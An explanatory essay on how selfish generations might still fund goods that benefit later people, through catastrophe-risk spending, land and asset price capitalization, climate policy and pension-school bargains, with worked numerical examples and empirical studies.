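Suppose that 100 times as many Americans will live in the future as are alive today, and that extinction would prevent all those lives. If each of them counted as much as a living person, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth over $330 trillion, more than ten years of American output, instead of $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on such valuations would have to raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care, and would lose the support of most of its citizens.

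They argue that the two policies differ much less in safety than in cost. The most effective measures against AI and pandemic risk already pass a selfish cost-benefit test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. If safer research halves the chance of spread, the overall risk falls by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection then halves the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, the overall risk falls by only another 0.25 points.

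A little concern for later people matters more when the selfish case for spending is marginal. Jones also modelled a society that gives weight to one future generation as large as the present one. With the units matched and a risk of 1 per cent, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk rises from nothing to about 5 per cent.

Strictly selfish people would not pay for some goods at all. Refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, for example, would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding them with what citizens would give for moral reasons. They think extensive refuges could be built for $1.65 billion a year, which Americans would provide if they were willing to pay an average of $5 each. A mostly selfish population might agree to that.

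Selfish people also have no reason to prevent a disaster that will come after their deaths, unless the prospect of it lowers the price of something they own today, as it might with coastal land. About 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. For a catastrophe in 2150, the share would be close to zero. Selfish people will therefore pay for a laboratory safety rule that protects people both now and in 2150, but only as much as the protection is worth to them now.

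### Whether richer societies buy more safety

If people buy more safety as they get richer, later generations may spend enough on it even if each one looks after only itself. Health care provides some evidence that people do. In NBER Reporter (2013), Jones described research with Robert Hall noting that health spending had risen as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data. They explain the rise by the falling value of extra consumption. A third car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra year of life is still valuable.

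In the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the same effect determines whether civilization survives. Better technology allows more consumption but also makes the world more dangerous. Society can reduce the danger by consuming only part of what it could. In the paper's example, the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the fraction consumed, so consuming half of what it could would cut a society's risk to a quarter.

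A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises as technology improves. Once people are rich enough, they give up more and more consumption for safety, and the risk falls. In a simulation that sets today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year, the risk rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself. This rise and fall is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

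Long-term survival is possible in the model only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half when consumption doubles. If it falls more slowly, people always want more consumption, and the risk never shrinks fast enough. This condition does not depend on how heavily society discounts the future. A generation that cares only about itself can be treated roughly as a society with a high discount rate. Selfish generations could therefore also bring the risk down, though they would start later and accept more risk along the way.

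The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that the model made consumption the source of danger, when the worst risks probably come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers this criticism by making technology the source. In a December 2025 revision, they add that stopping technological progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist, and that the growth rate with the lowest overall risk is typically above zero.

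The argument assumes that one planner decides for everybody. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the risk may not decline if people cannot coordinate. Health spending is weak evidence on whether they can, because most medical care benefits the patient who receives it, which leaves no chance to free-ride.

### Why actual spending falls short

The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. If people alive today would gain from spending much more, something other than selfishness towards future generations must be stopping them.

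Part of the answer is free-riding. The $400 billion programme would cost about $1,200 per American and, on the cautious assumptions, be worth about $1,570 to each American now alive. But an American who contributed $1,200 alone would get back less than a thousandth of a cent in extra safety. Campaigning for the programme has the same drawback.

A tax solves the free-rider problem within a country but not between countries. The programme would bring the United States $646 billion in benefits, so the country would gain even if it paid the whole cost. A country of 10 million people would get about $20 billion from the same cut in risk, and it does best by letting the United States pay. The United States would not pay alone for a further measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by another 0.1 percentage points, although a coalition of countries would gain by sharing the bill. AI companies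 face a similar problem. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

Politicians have a further reason to hold back, which is that voters would see the programme's cost in the budget but not its benefit. The programme might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a global catastrophe over the decade, and even if it did prevent one, voters would not know that the government had saved them. In 2022 Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it turned the Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act, during a pandemic that had already killed about a million Americans.

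Shulman and Thornley's remedy is for people who care about the long-term future to do the campaigning, since they would willingly bear costs that a selfish citizen would leave to others. These campaigners could ask governments to extend to catastrophes the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to major regulations. The selfish majority would pay the tax and gain from it. Shulman and Thornley add that campaigners should commit not to push for more than citizens are willing to pay for, because voters who feared being taxed for the sake of the distant future might reject the whole programme.

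## Land and asset prices: how owners profit from benefits that come after them

Buyers pay more for an asset when they expect future benefits from owning it. This effect, called capitalization, gives selfish owners a reason to pay for benefits that will go to strangers long after the owners have sold. Land is the usual example, because it lasts and its owners can sell it to the next generation.

### A levee and a hundred landowners

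Suppose a river regularly floods a valley divided into 100 plots. A levee would cost $1 million, or $10,000 per plot, and would save each plot $600 a year in flood damage for ever. At 5 per cent interest, that saving is worth $12,000 per plot today, so the levee is worth building.

One of the owners plans to sell in five years and move away. The damage avoided in those five years is worth only about $2,600 today. If owners counted nothing but the damage avoided before they sold, only those who expected to stay about 37 years or more would vote for the levee.

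But whoever buys the plot in year five will also save $600 a year forever, so they should be willing to pay $12,000 more for it than for a plot that floods.

| Value today to an owner who sells in five years | |
|---|---|
| Flood damage avoided before the sale | $2,600 |
| Higher sale price | $9,400 |
| Total benefit | $12,000 |
| Share of the cost | $10,000 |
| Net gain | $2,000 |

A strictly selfish owner therefore votes yes. The total is $12,000 whenever the owner sells, because selling later means more years without floods but a longer wait for the higher sale price, so owners with very different plans can agree on the levee. But an owner who plans to die in the house and doesn't care about heirs gets only the years without floods, unless a bank will lend against the house's higher value.

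The buyer doesn't need to care about the distant future either, since they expect to sell to someone else who will also pay for a dry plot. Each later owner has the same reason to maintain the levee. The commitment problem does not arise, because later people must pay to get the land.

The owners still need a binding vote, because an owner who gave $10,000 voluntarily would pay for a hundredth of the levee and gain only about $120.

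The owners' gain depends on what buyers will pay. An owner who sells in five years would lose money if the levee raised the sale price by less than about 79 per cent of what it is worth to the buyer. The interest rate matters even more, especially when the benefits start late.

| Value today of saving $600 a year for ever | At 3% | At 5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings start now | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,600 |
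| Savings start in 50 years | $4,600 | $1,000 | $290 |
| Savings start in 100 years | $1,000 | $90 | $10 |

At 7 per cent, the owners would vote the levee down. At any of these rates, they would pay little for a levee that the valley will not need for a century.

### Goods that land prices miss

Land prices reflect what a public good does for land, which can differ from what it does for people. Kotlikoff and Rosenthal (1990), in *Some Inefficiency Implications of Generational Politics and Exchange*, worked out the consequences in a model with two generations. The first generation gets no direct benefit from the public good, but it owns all the land and will sell it to the second. It taxes itself to build the good as long as another dollar of tax per owner raises the price of a plot by more than a dollar. Its rule and the efficient rule are:

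Selfish owners stop when dp/dτ = 1

An efficient society stops when n × MB = 1

p is the price of a plot, τ is the tax per owner and n is the number of later residents. The second rule is Samuelson's, where MB is each later resident's marginal benefit. The two rules agree only in special cases.

A cure for a disease is worth as much to someone with a small garden as to someone with a large farm, so nobody would pay more for land because of it. The first generation would therefore spend nothing on the cure, however many lives it would save.

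Selfish owners can also build too much. Suppose a new road makes everybody want a larger plot. The amount of land is fixed, so buyers only bid up the price. A road worth $8,000 to each buyer might raise the price of a plot by $12,000. Owners would then be willing to spend $10,000 a plot on it, and the buyers would be worse off.

Competition between regions makes up part of the shortfall. Kotlikoff and Rosenthal also considered two regions, each with public goods that only its own residents enjoy. A region with better parks attracts buyers from the other, so its land becomes more expensive even if parks do nothing for the land itself. In that case, an extra dollar of benefit raises the land price by 50 cents in the region that pays and lowers it by 50 cents in the other. Each region therefore stops building too soon, when another dollar of spending would still bring later residents two dollars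 of benefit. With ten equal regions, the rise in the region that pays is 90 cents, and with a great many regions it is almost a dollar.

### Towns that compete for buyers

Driskill, John Conley and Ping Wang modeled a country of many small towns. People buy a house when young, enjoy the streets and parks that earlier residents left, and vote on how much to add. When old, they sell the house and leave. Whatever they add benefits only the next residents.

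In this model, selfish voters add exactly the efficient amount. The difference in house prices between two towns equals what the better streets and parks are worth to a buyer, plus what the buyer's generation saves by not building them. Voters who spend too little on their town lose more on the sale of their houses than they save in tax.

The result requires that at least one other town's prices stay the same when a single town changes its spending. For example, a new airport in San Diego should not affect house prices in Boston. Without this condition, beliefs about prices can be self-fulfilling. If everybody believed that building a subway in every town would add the cost of the subway plus $1 million to the price of every house, every town would build one, even the smallest towns where nobody needed it, and buyers would pay the higher prices.

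A national government faces no such competition. If voters choose one level of spending for all towns, the spending makes no town more attractive than another, so buyers have no reason to pay more for a house in any of them, and selfish voters provide nothing. Economists usually assign goods whose benefits cross town borders to the national government, because towns would free-ride on one another. But for long-lived goods, doing so removes the incentive that house prices gave the towns. A stable climate and basic research are long-lived, and their benefits are national or global, so the model offers no good way to fund them.

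In the model, housing booms and busts mostly do not harm investment. If prices rise equally everywhere, older sellers gain at the expense of younger buyers, but the price difference between a well-kept town and a neglected one stays the same, and so does the incentive to invest. Very high prices can reduce investment by leaving young people with too little money. If the efficient level of investment takes a third of a young person's income but a house costs three-quarters of it, only a quarter is left, so the town must invest too little. Very low prices are also a problem, because a price cannot fall below zero. If a house is worth a fifth of a year's income, neglecting the town can cost its owner at most that fifth, and voters will not invest more than that to protect it.

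Driskill suspects that most places avoid both extremes. His possible exceptions are New York and San Francisco, where the young may be too poor after buying a house to vote for public spending, and Detroit and Rochester, where houses may be too cheap for investment to seem worthwhile.

### Paying with a land tax

*How to Protect Future Generations Using Tax Base Restrictions* (Rangel 2002) shows how a national government can use land prices. The method depends on which tax later people will pay.

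Suppose the living can repair a sea wall for $100. If they don't, the next generation will have to spend $150 on it, raised through either a fixed tax on each unit of land or an income tax. Rangel's model leaves out interest.

| | Land tax | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that the repair saves later people | $150 | $150 |
| Rise in the value of land today | $150 | at most $45 |
| Cost of the repair | $100 | $100 |
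| Result for today's owners | gain $50 | lose at least $55 |

Under a land tax, the landowner owes the tax, so a buyer will pay $150 more for land that comes with a $150 smaller tax bill. Under an income tax, the repair makes later people $150 richer whether or not they buy land, and they spend only some of that on land. If they spend 30 per cent of any extra income on land, its value rises by at most $45.

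The choice of tax also affects borrowing. Suppose the living borrow $100, spend it on themselves and leave the debt to their successors. Under a land tax, land falls in value by $100, so they gain nothing. Under an income tax, land falls in value by at most $30, so they gain at least $70. A selfish generation whose government relies on an income tax will therefore borrow as much as it can.

Under a land tax, owners of large and small plots agree on how much to invest, because each owner's share of the cost matches their share of the gain. A progressive income tax can do better than the table suggests. A middle-income voter who owns 1 per cent of the land but pays only half a per cent of the tax may vote for the sea wall even if it raises the total value of land by less than it costs. Rangel concluded that a land tax still works better at plausible levels of progressivity.

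The land tax works only for goods that later people would otherwise buy for themselves at a higher price, because extra spending now on anything else would not lower their taxes. Later people can't bring back an extinct species at any price, so land buyers would pay nothing extra because a species had survived, and selfish owners would not protect it. Rangel found that under either tax, people alive now invest nothing in goods that only they can provide and only later people enjoy.

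Introducing a land tax is also hard. As soon as voters expect it, the price of land falls by the value of all future tax payments, so current owners lose while later generations gain. Rangel thought that the government might have to compensate current owners from other taxes. The land tax would pay only for debts and programmes that affect later generations, and the government could pay for everything else however it liked.

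A tax on any other durable asset in fixed supply would have the same effect. Rangel suggested taxing art made before the twentieth century. Houses are less suitable than bare land because developers build more of them when prices rise, which keeps prices from rising by the full saving.

### Whether buyers really pay

American school districts ask voters to approve borrowing for new buildings, and some of these referendums pass or fail by a handful of votes. Districts where the vote narrowly passed should be much like those where it narrowly failed, so a later difference in house prices is probably due to the buildings. Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein compared such districts in *The Value of School Facilities* (2010) and found that house prices rose where the referendum passed. Better test scores and changes in the kind of people who moved in explained little of the rise, so the researchers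 concluded that parents value other things that new buildings provide, such as safety.

Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *What Works and for Whom?*, applied a similar method to 29 states. On average, more spending on school buildings raised both test scores and house prices, but the effects depended on the type of project. Spending on basic infrastructure, such as heating and ventilation, or on removing pollutants raised test scores but not house prices, while spending on athletic facilities raised house prices but not test scores. Homeowners who cared only about sale price would therefore vote for a sports field over cleaner air, even though future pupils would learn more with cleaner air.

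Evidence on real levees is mixed. Bradt and Aldy, in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared repeated sales of the same homes and found that levees raised the value of the homes they protected by 3 to 4 per cent. That gain would match the $12,000 in the example only for a home worth $300,000 to $400,000. According to an earlier summary of the research, published under the same title by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC) in 2023, the total gain in home values did not exceed the cost of building the levees. Homeowners who had to pay the whole cost would therefore have had no selfish reason to build a typical levee. The comparison of gains and costs leaves out any effect on shops, factories and roads.

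Capitalization makes owners consider the people who will own their land later, but not their neighbours. Levees can worsen flooding nearby, and Bradt and Aldy found that they lowered home values there by 1 to 5 per cent. The 100 owners in the example gain $200,000 between them after paying for their levee. If it took 1 per cent off the value of 100 neighbouring homes worth $300,000 each, the neighbours would lose $300,000 in total, but the owners would still vote to build it.

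Prices may also respond slowly. Robert C. Jones Jr. of the University of Miami described a study of flood protection in Miami-Dade County, Florida, where homes near completed projects had risen in value by nearly 10 per cent after five years, with only about half of that effect appearing in the first year. Visible projects, such as raised roads, affected prices more than pumping stations did, and buyers seemed to notice the less visible ones only once there were fewer floods. In the levee example, an owner who sold after one year with half the full increase would recover about $6,300 of the $10,000 cost.

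This delay suggests that buyers respond partly to what they have already seen. Nobody will see the benefit of preventing a catastrophe a century from now. Some evidence suggests that buyers also look ahead, though. Karp, Peri and Rezai (2021), in *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy*, cite research showing that US land prices reflect climate forecasts and that markets where traders bet on the weather follow climate models' predictions.

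### Climate policy and the price of capital

If climate forecasts already lower the price of land, landowners have a selfish interest in a better climate, but no town can stop global warming by itself. The same incentive might work across a whole economy. Factories, machines and buildings would be worth more in a stable climate, so their owners might favour cutting emissions to protect the price.

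Most economic models of climate policy rule out this possibility by assuming that people can turn a unit of output into either a unit of consumption or a unit of capital. Under this assumption, an old machine never sells for more than it costs to make a new one, whatever happens to the climate.

Karp and Rezai, in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (2012, final version 2014), assumed the opposite, that the amount of capital is fixed and its price can move. In their model, some people work in factories and others use a natural resource that nobody owns, such as a fishery. Because anyone may fish, too many people do. A tax on fish makes everybody poorer at first, since wages and profits buy less. As the fish recover, they become cheaper, and a factory's profits buy more in every later year.

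The price of a factory depends on all those later profits, so it rises as soon as the tax begins. The old own the factories and sell them to the young, so the old gain even though they will die before the fish recover. The young lose because their wages buy less. But the old gain enough to give the young a larger share of the tax revenue in return for their support. Every generation can then be better off, even though everyone in the model is strictly selfish and nobody can borrow from the future. The main conflict is between the young and old who are alive when the policy starts.

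In a later working paper, *Asset prices and climate policy*, Karp and Rezai allowed people in their model to build new capital and still concluded that asset markets could lead selfish people to cut emissions significantly. The result was weaker in a model with more conventional assumptions that they later built with Alessandro Peri.

### Why cutting emissions can lower the price

Cutting emissions affects the price of capital in two ways. It makes production more expensive today, so the young have less income with which to buy capital from the old, which lowers the price. It also reduces future climate damage, so capital bought today will be more productive and earn more later. This raises the price if the young respond to the higher return by saving more.

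When the return on saving rises, people might save more, because a dollar saved now buys more later, or less, because they need fewer savings to reach the same standard of living in old age. The balance depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption over time when the return changes. People save more if this elasticity is above one and less if it is below one.

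To illustrate the difference, suppose that people have the preferences Karp and colleagues assumed, and that a better climate raises what each dollar saved in youth returns in old age from $2.00 to $2.20.

| Elasticity | Share of income saved if a dollar returns $2.00 | Share of income saved if a dollar returns $2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 36.1% |

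With an elasticity of 2, the young want more capital and bid up its price. The old gain from selling at the higher price, and the young gain because their savings earn more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the young want less capital and the price falls. The old lose, but the young still gain because they buy capital cheaply and it earns more later. Karp and colleagues proved that a small cut in emissions moves the welfare of young and old in the same direction only if the elasticity is above one. Climate models usually use 0.5, a value at which the old and the young disagree about such a cut.

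Owners of fossil fuel companies are the most obvious losers from climate policy. Karp and colleagues put the value of those companies at about $5 trillion, compared with $284 trillion for all the world's financial assets. An investor who owns a little of everything should therefore care more about how climate policy affects their other assets.

### How far selfish policy falls short

Karp and colleagues then estimated how much a selfish society would do. They took most of their figures for climate damage and costs from DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. In their model, people live for two periods of 35 years, and in each period the government chooses the policy that is best for the young and old alive at the time. It cannot borrow from later generations or bind them. They compared this government with a planner who counts the welfare of all generations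 and discounts it by only 1 per cent a year. The carbon taxes below are for the first period and have been converted into dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | $300 | $7.40 |
| Selfish, young have 80% of the influence | $12 | $3.80 |
| Selfish, young have 50% of the influence | $9 | $3.00 |
| Selfish, young have 20% of the influence | $5 | $1.40 |

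If young and old have equal influence, the selfish tax is about 3 per cent of the planner's when the elasticity is 2, and about 40 per cent when it is 0.5. The gap is smaller at 0.5 because the planner sets a much lower tax. In this kind of model, a low elasticity means that an extra dollar is worth much less to richer people, and the planner expects later generations to be richer. Even the planner's $7.40 a tonne is far below the estimates of about $40 that Karp and colleagues mention. They attribute this to optimistic assumptions about technology and to the model's long periods, which delay the benefits well beyond the costs.

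The young matter because they will live through the second period. Most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide occurs within about a decade, so someone under 35 who pays to cut emissions will benefit personally. At an elasticity of 0.5, if the young have 80 per cent of the influence, total emissions stay almost identical to the planner's for 160 years, even though the tax starts at about half the planner's. If the young have 20 per cent of the influence, emissions are almost as high as with no policy. With equal influence, emissions are about halfway between these two levels for the first 175 years.

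These results combine two motives. The young want a better climate for themselves, and the owners of capital want its price to rise. *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy* (Karp, Peri and Rezai 2024), the published version of the research, separates the two. Young people's concern for their own later consumption reduces emissions significantly, while the change in asset prices has only a small effect. Cutting emissions is therefore more like buying protection against a pandemic, where selfish people pay for benefits they will live to see, than like building a levee.

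The study's subtitle is "Empower the Young!", but this would be difficult to do in practice. CU Boulder's *Exploring selfish incentives for pursuing climate policy* explains that the model's young generation ranges from infants to 35-year-olds. Many of them can't vote, so a real electorate would give the young less than the half share of influence they have in the model's middle case. The model also treats the world as one country, and asset prices do nothing to stop countries from free-riding on one another.

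### Countries that act alone

The young may oppose climate policy if their country acts alone. *The Politics of Carbon Pricing* (Rezai and van der Ploeg, 2026) models a small country that limits its emissions while the rest of the world does not. The carbon price lowers wages, but savings still earn the world interest rate, which the country is too small to affect. If the country has lent more abroad than it has borrowed, the young lose most, because they live on wages and the old live on savings. If it has borrowed more than it has lent, the old lose most, because they must pay down their debts when incomes fall.

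A small country's emissions barely affect the climate, so if it cuts them, its young people pay for an improvement they will hardly notice. This removes the main motive for paying in the model of Karp and colleagues. Owners of capital lose their motive too, because such a small improvement does not raise the price of their assets.

Asset owners can still gain from a carbon price, but at workers' expense. Annicchiarico, Sahuc and Vermandel found in *Intergenerational Redistribution in the Green Transition* (2026) that carbon pricing in the euro area systematically moves resources between age groups. According to a policy brief from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, carbon pricing lowers wages by raising firms' costs, and raises the real value of savings by weakening demand and slowing inflation. Retired people therefore gain whether or not the climate improves, so their support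 for a carbon price would not show that they were willing to pay for one.

Waiting makes it harder to win political support for a carbon price. Rezai and van der Ploeg found that a country that delays needs a much higher carbon price to stay within the same limit on emissions, especially if it is in debt. They also found that a government could win a majority by borrowing to pass part of the cost to later taxpayers, and that it would need to borrow less if it also cut taxes on wages.

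## Pensions: how the next generation can reward investment in it

Workers who own no land can't profit from a better future by selling land, but today's children will decide how large a pension to pay them when they are old. If those children will pay only the people who invested in them, even selfish workers have a reason to invest.

Rangel worked out this bargain in a 2003 paper on intergenerational goods, subtitled "Why Is Social Security Good for the Environment?" In the model, only workers pay for these goods. Forward goods, such as schooling or a clean environment, benefit people younger than the workers, while backward goods, such as state pensions or care for ageing parents, benefit the old.

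### Paying pensions only to those who paid for schools

Suppose schools cost each worker 1, pensions cost each worker 4, and a pension is worth 6 to the person who receives it, all in today's money. Everybody follows the same rule. Workers always pay for schools, and they pay pensions only to old people who kept the rule when they were working.

The table gives a worker's gain or loss from each choice, if the worker expects the next generation to keep the rule.

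| The worker pays for | If the old kept the rule | If the old broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and pensions | 6 − 5 = **1** | −5 |
| Schools only | −1 | 6 − 1 = **5** |
| Pensions only | −4 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The rule is an equilibrium because keeping it is a worker's best choice in both columns. If the elders kept it, the worker pays 5, receives 6 and ends up 1 ahead. If the elders broke it, the worker pays only for schools and ends up 5 ahead. Giving a pension to elders who broke the rule would also break it, so the worker would lose their own pension.

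Game theorists call this a trigger strategy, because bad behaviour triggers a punishment. Here the punishment falls only on the generation that misbehaved, and cooperation resumes immediately afterwards. The threat is credible because refusing to pay saves the workers money.

Without pensions, selfish people would stop paying for schools, because children who were denied schooling would have no pension to withhold in return. They could retaliate only by refusing to pay for their own children's schooling, which would not hurt the people who had refused to pay for theirs. Pensions can survive without schools, because old people care whether the next generation pays pensions.

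The table leaves out the schooling that workers received as children. It may have been worth 10 to them, but they have had it whether they pay now or not. Joining in must therefore pay from this point on. Rangel's condition is:

V(w − b − f) + B(b′) ≥ V(w) + B(0)

Here w is the worker's lifetime wealth, b and f are the worker's spending on pensions and on forward goods, and b′ is the pension the worker will receive. V measures the value of the worker's own consumption, and B measures the value of the pension. In the example, the condition is 6 ≥ 4 + 1. Rangel proved that selfish generations can sustain a pattern of spending only if it meets this condition for every generation, and that a rule like the one above can sustain any pattern that does.

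### What the future gets out of it does not matter

The pension in the example leaves a surplus of 2, so workers will pay for forward goods that cost up to 2. They won't fund a good that costs 3, even if it would bring later people benefits worth 300, but they may fund one that costs 1 even if it brings later people only 0.5. Rangel found that an investment's return, its riskiness and how long it takes to pay off don't affect whether selfish people will fund it.

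Under a conditional pension, a benefit that arrives in a thousand years is no harder to fund than one that arrives next year, because the payers collect their reward in retirement either way. Landowners, by contrast, would pay almost nothing for a levee that their valley will not need for a century. However, the pension arrangement does not direct money towards the most valuable goods.

Workers have an extra reason to pay if they benefit from the good themselves. Rangel therefore expected voters to support laws that bring benefits quickly, such as America's Clean Air Act, more readily than measures against global warming.

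### Why a pension can be worth more than it costs

One possible reason is growth. In a pay-as-you-go pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensions. A person who paid 4 can receive 6 if there are 50 per cent more workers, or if wages are 50 per cent higher, by the time they retire.

That is not enough to make the pension a good deal, because the worker could have saved the 4 instead. At 3 per cent interest, those savings would have grown to almost 10 in thirty years. Growth alone makes a pension better than saving only if total wages grow faster than the interest rate.

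Rangel's model has no growth, but a surplus can still arise within a family because the old may value help more than what their children give up to provide it. For example, children can insure their retired parents against risks that financial markets do not cover, such as losing much of their wealth to a crime.

With a state pension, the surplus comes from contributions that voters have already made. In Rangel's voting model, people work from their twenties to their sixties and draw a pension in their seventies and eighties. Suppose that workers pay $5,000 a year. With five groups of workers for every two of retirees, that provides a pension of $12,500 a year. At 3 per cent interest, keeping the system is worth the following to each group:

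| Voter's age | Value today of keeping the pension | Votes for the pension | Votes for a forward good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | −$101,000 | No | No |
| 30s | −$69,000 | No | No |
| 40s | −$25,000 | No | No |
| 50s | $34,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 60s | $112,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 70s | $218,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 80s | $125,000 | Yes | No |

Selfish people in their twenties would abolish the pension and save for themselves. People in their fifties have already paid in for three decades and have only two decades of payments left before they receive a pension, so they would keep it. The system survives by four votes to three. Rangel cites the economist Henning Bohn's calculations that American social security is also a bad deal for young voters but a good one for voters at or above the median age.

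### Older voters can help the future

In the last column, the forward good loses by three votes to four. People in their fifties, sixties and seventies will pay for it to protect their future pensions, as long as it costs them less than those pensions are worth. People in their eighties will not live to collect another decade's pension, so they vote against any tax that benefits the young.

If everybody over fifty were twice as likely to vote as younger people, the forward good would win by six votes to five. An ageing electorate can therefore be better for future generations, depending on which age groups grow. More voters in their sixties help the forward good, but more in their eighties hurt it.

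### Guaranteed pensions remove the incentive

Making pensions secure can harm the young. Suppose a law guarantees half the pension, so workers must pay 2 and will receive 3 whatever they do about schools. Only the other half, which has a surplus of 1, still depends on whether they pay for schools. Workers will now pay at most 1 for schools, compared with up to 2 without the law. If the law guarantees the whole pension, they will pay nothing for schools.

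A law that guarantees some spending on schools has the opposite effect. If everybody must pay at least 1 for schools, a worker who breaks the rule ends up 1 behind instead of breaking even, so workers would pay up to 3 to keep their pensions. Rangel points out that the living have an incentive to pass a law protecting pensions but not one protecting forward goods such as schools.

Private retirement accounts would also break the link between pensions and investment in the next generation if the law kept later governments from taxing them away, because retirees would no longer need anything from the young. Poutvaara (2001) argues in *Gerontocracy Revisited* that land could take the place of pensions. Educated workers produce more and bid up the price of land, so landowners may pay for other people's schooling. In one of Poutvaara's examples, where landowners sell their land twenty years after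 paying for schools, this works only if the interest rate is below 1.2 per cent a year. It also requires educated workers to stay where they are.

### Schooling as a loan

Rangel's workers pay for schools to avoid punishment. Boldrin and Montes (2004), in *The Intergenerational State*, describe a more direct exchange. Young people would gain by borrowing for their education, but few lenders offer these loans. Workers would like to invest in the young but have no way to. The state can arrange the loan by taxing workers to pay for schools and later taxing the former pupils to pay those workers a pension.

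The exchange is efficient only if the pension repays the school tax at the market interest rate. At 3 per cent, a worker who pays $1,000 for schools should receive about $2,430 thirty years later. The money would have grown to the same amount in a bank, so a selfish worker loses nothing. The former pupils gain if schooling has raised their earnings by more than $2,430. The return on the investment matters here, unlike in Rangel's bargain, because the pension comes out of it.

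Boldrin and Montes knew of no country whose laws link pensions to schooling in this way. Pensions usually depend on what people paid into the pension system, and those contributions do not depend on how much schooling they received. But Spain's rules of 1990–91 came close by accident. Assuming a stable population, they estimated that under these rules Spaniards in effect borrowed for their schooling at 4.26 per cent and earned 4.24 per cent on their school taxes.

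Population ageing upsets this balance. For Spaniards born in 1990, the return on school taxes would be 6.9 per cent if future governments kept spending per person constant, but 2.2 per cent if they kept taxes per person constant. Boldrin and Montes concluded in *Assessing the efficiency of public education and pensions* (2009) that the Spanish system was far from efficient once they allowed for demographic change.

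In *The Intergenerational Welfare State* (2013), a pension compensates the first workers who pay for schools, so the exchange can begin without making any generation worse off. If educated generations also make it easier for later ones to learn, the state can eventually phase the pensions out.

### Do ageing electorates cut school spending?

*Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (Poterba, 1997) compared 48 American states at ten-year intervals from 1960 to 1990. States where the share of elderly residents rose spent less per child on schools, especially where the elderly and the children belonged to different racial groups. These results fit a simple contest between generations better than they fit Rangel's bargain.

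Local evidence is less clear. *Education Spending in an Aging America* (Harris, Evans and Schwab, 2001) found that elderly residents reduced school spending only modestly in individual districts, though they did reduce what states spent. One explanation is that older homeowners expect good local schools, but not state spending, to raise the price of their houses. If so, the housing market rewards them for investing in the young, rather than their pensions.

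Gallagher, Persky and Kurban (2018) found that in suburban districts, more elderly residents per pupil meant more money per pupil. Older households pushed tax rates down, but they also paid school taxes without sending children to the schools, so they helped the young without necessarily wanting to.

These studies measure how school budgets change as the population ages, and many things besides pensions affect those budgets. Theory does not settle the matter either. In the model in *Politics of Public Education and Pension with Endogenous Fertility* (Uchida and Ono, 2024), longer lives lead to smaller families, a lower share of GDP for education and a higher share for pensions.

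### Do voters link the two programmes?

The bargain requires workers to believe that their pensions depend on what they do for the young. Rangel conceded that people do not seem to link social security and the environment in public debate. The connection may be clearer within families, where parents can see that how they treat their children affects how their children will treat them.

Montolio, Piolatto and Salvadori (2022) provide some evidence of a link, concluding that voters' support for public education grows as pensions become more generous and more redistributive. They explain that schooling makes future workers more productive, so those workers will pay more tax to finance the pensions of today's workers. This is closer to the loan described by Boldrin and Montes than to a threat of punishment.

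Retired people have less reason to take part, since they will not live long after today's pupils start work. *Between Solidarity and Self-Interest* reports a survey experiment in eight western European countries, in which elderly respondents were much less likely to support more spending on education if it meant cutting pensions. Those who trusted other people more were more willing to accept this trade-off.

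Doubt about later governments is another obstacle. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* describes a survey in which Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about a social security reform that would bring sacrifices now and larger gains later. People were reluctant mainly because they were unsure whether the reform would work and whether future leaders would honour it. Neither their patience with money nor their age explained the reluctance. People who doubt that a government will keep an explicit promise also have little reason to rely on an unwritten promise to reward their investment.

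### The equilibrium in which nobody invests

The standing objection to Rangel's theory is that its model also allows many other outcomes. If workers expect no pension regardless of what they do, they pay for neither pensions nor schools, and their successors do the same. If they expect a pension whether or not they pay for schools, they pay 4 toward pensions, later receive 6, and spend nothing on schools.

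If schooling is worth 10 to a child, each person's lifetime gain is 11 when pensions depend on having paid for schools, 2 when pensions are unconditional, and 0 when nobody pays for either. All three outcomes are equilibria, and the theory does not predict which a society will reach.

Cooperation also requires people to know what generations long before them did. Suppose the old paid no pensions when they were working. Today's workers must know whether the old were cheating or punishing cheats. That depends on what the generation before the old had done, which may depend in turn on what an even earlier generation did, and so on. Rangel cites a proof by the economist Venkataraman Bhaskar that cooperation in this kind of game breaks down if people can observe only a fixed number of past generations.

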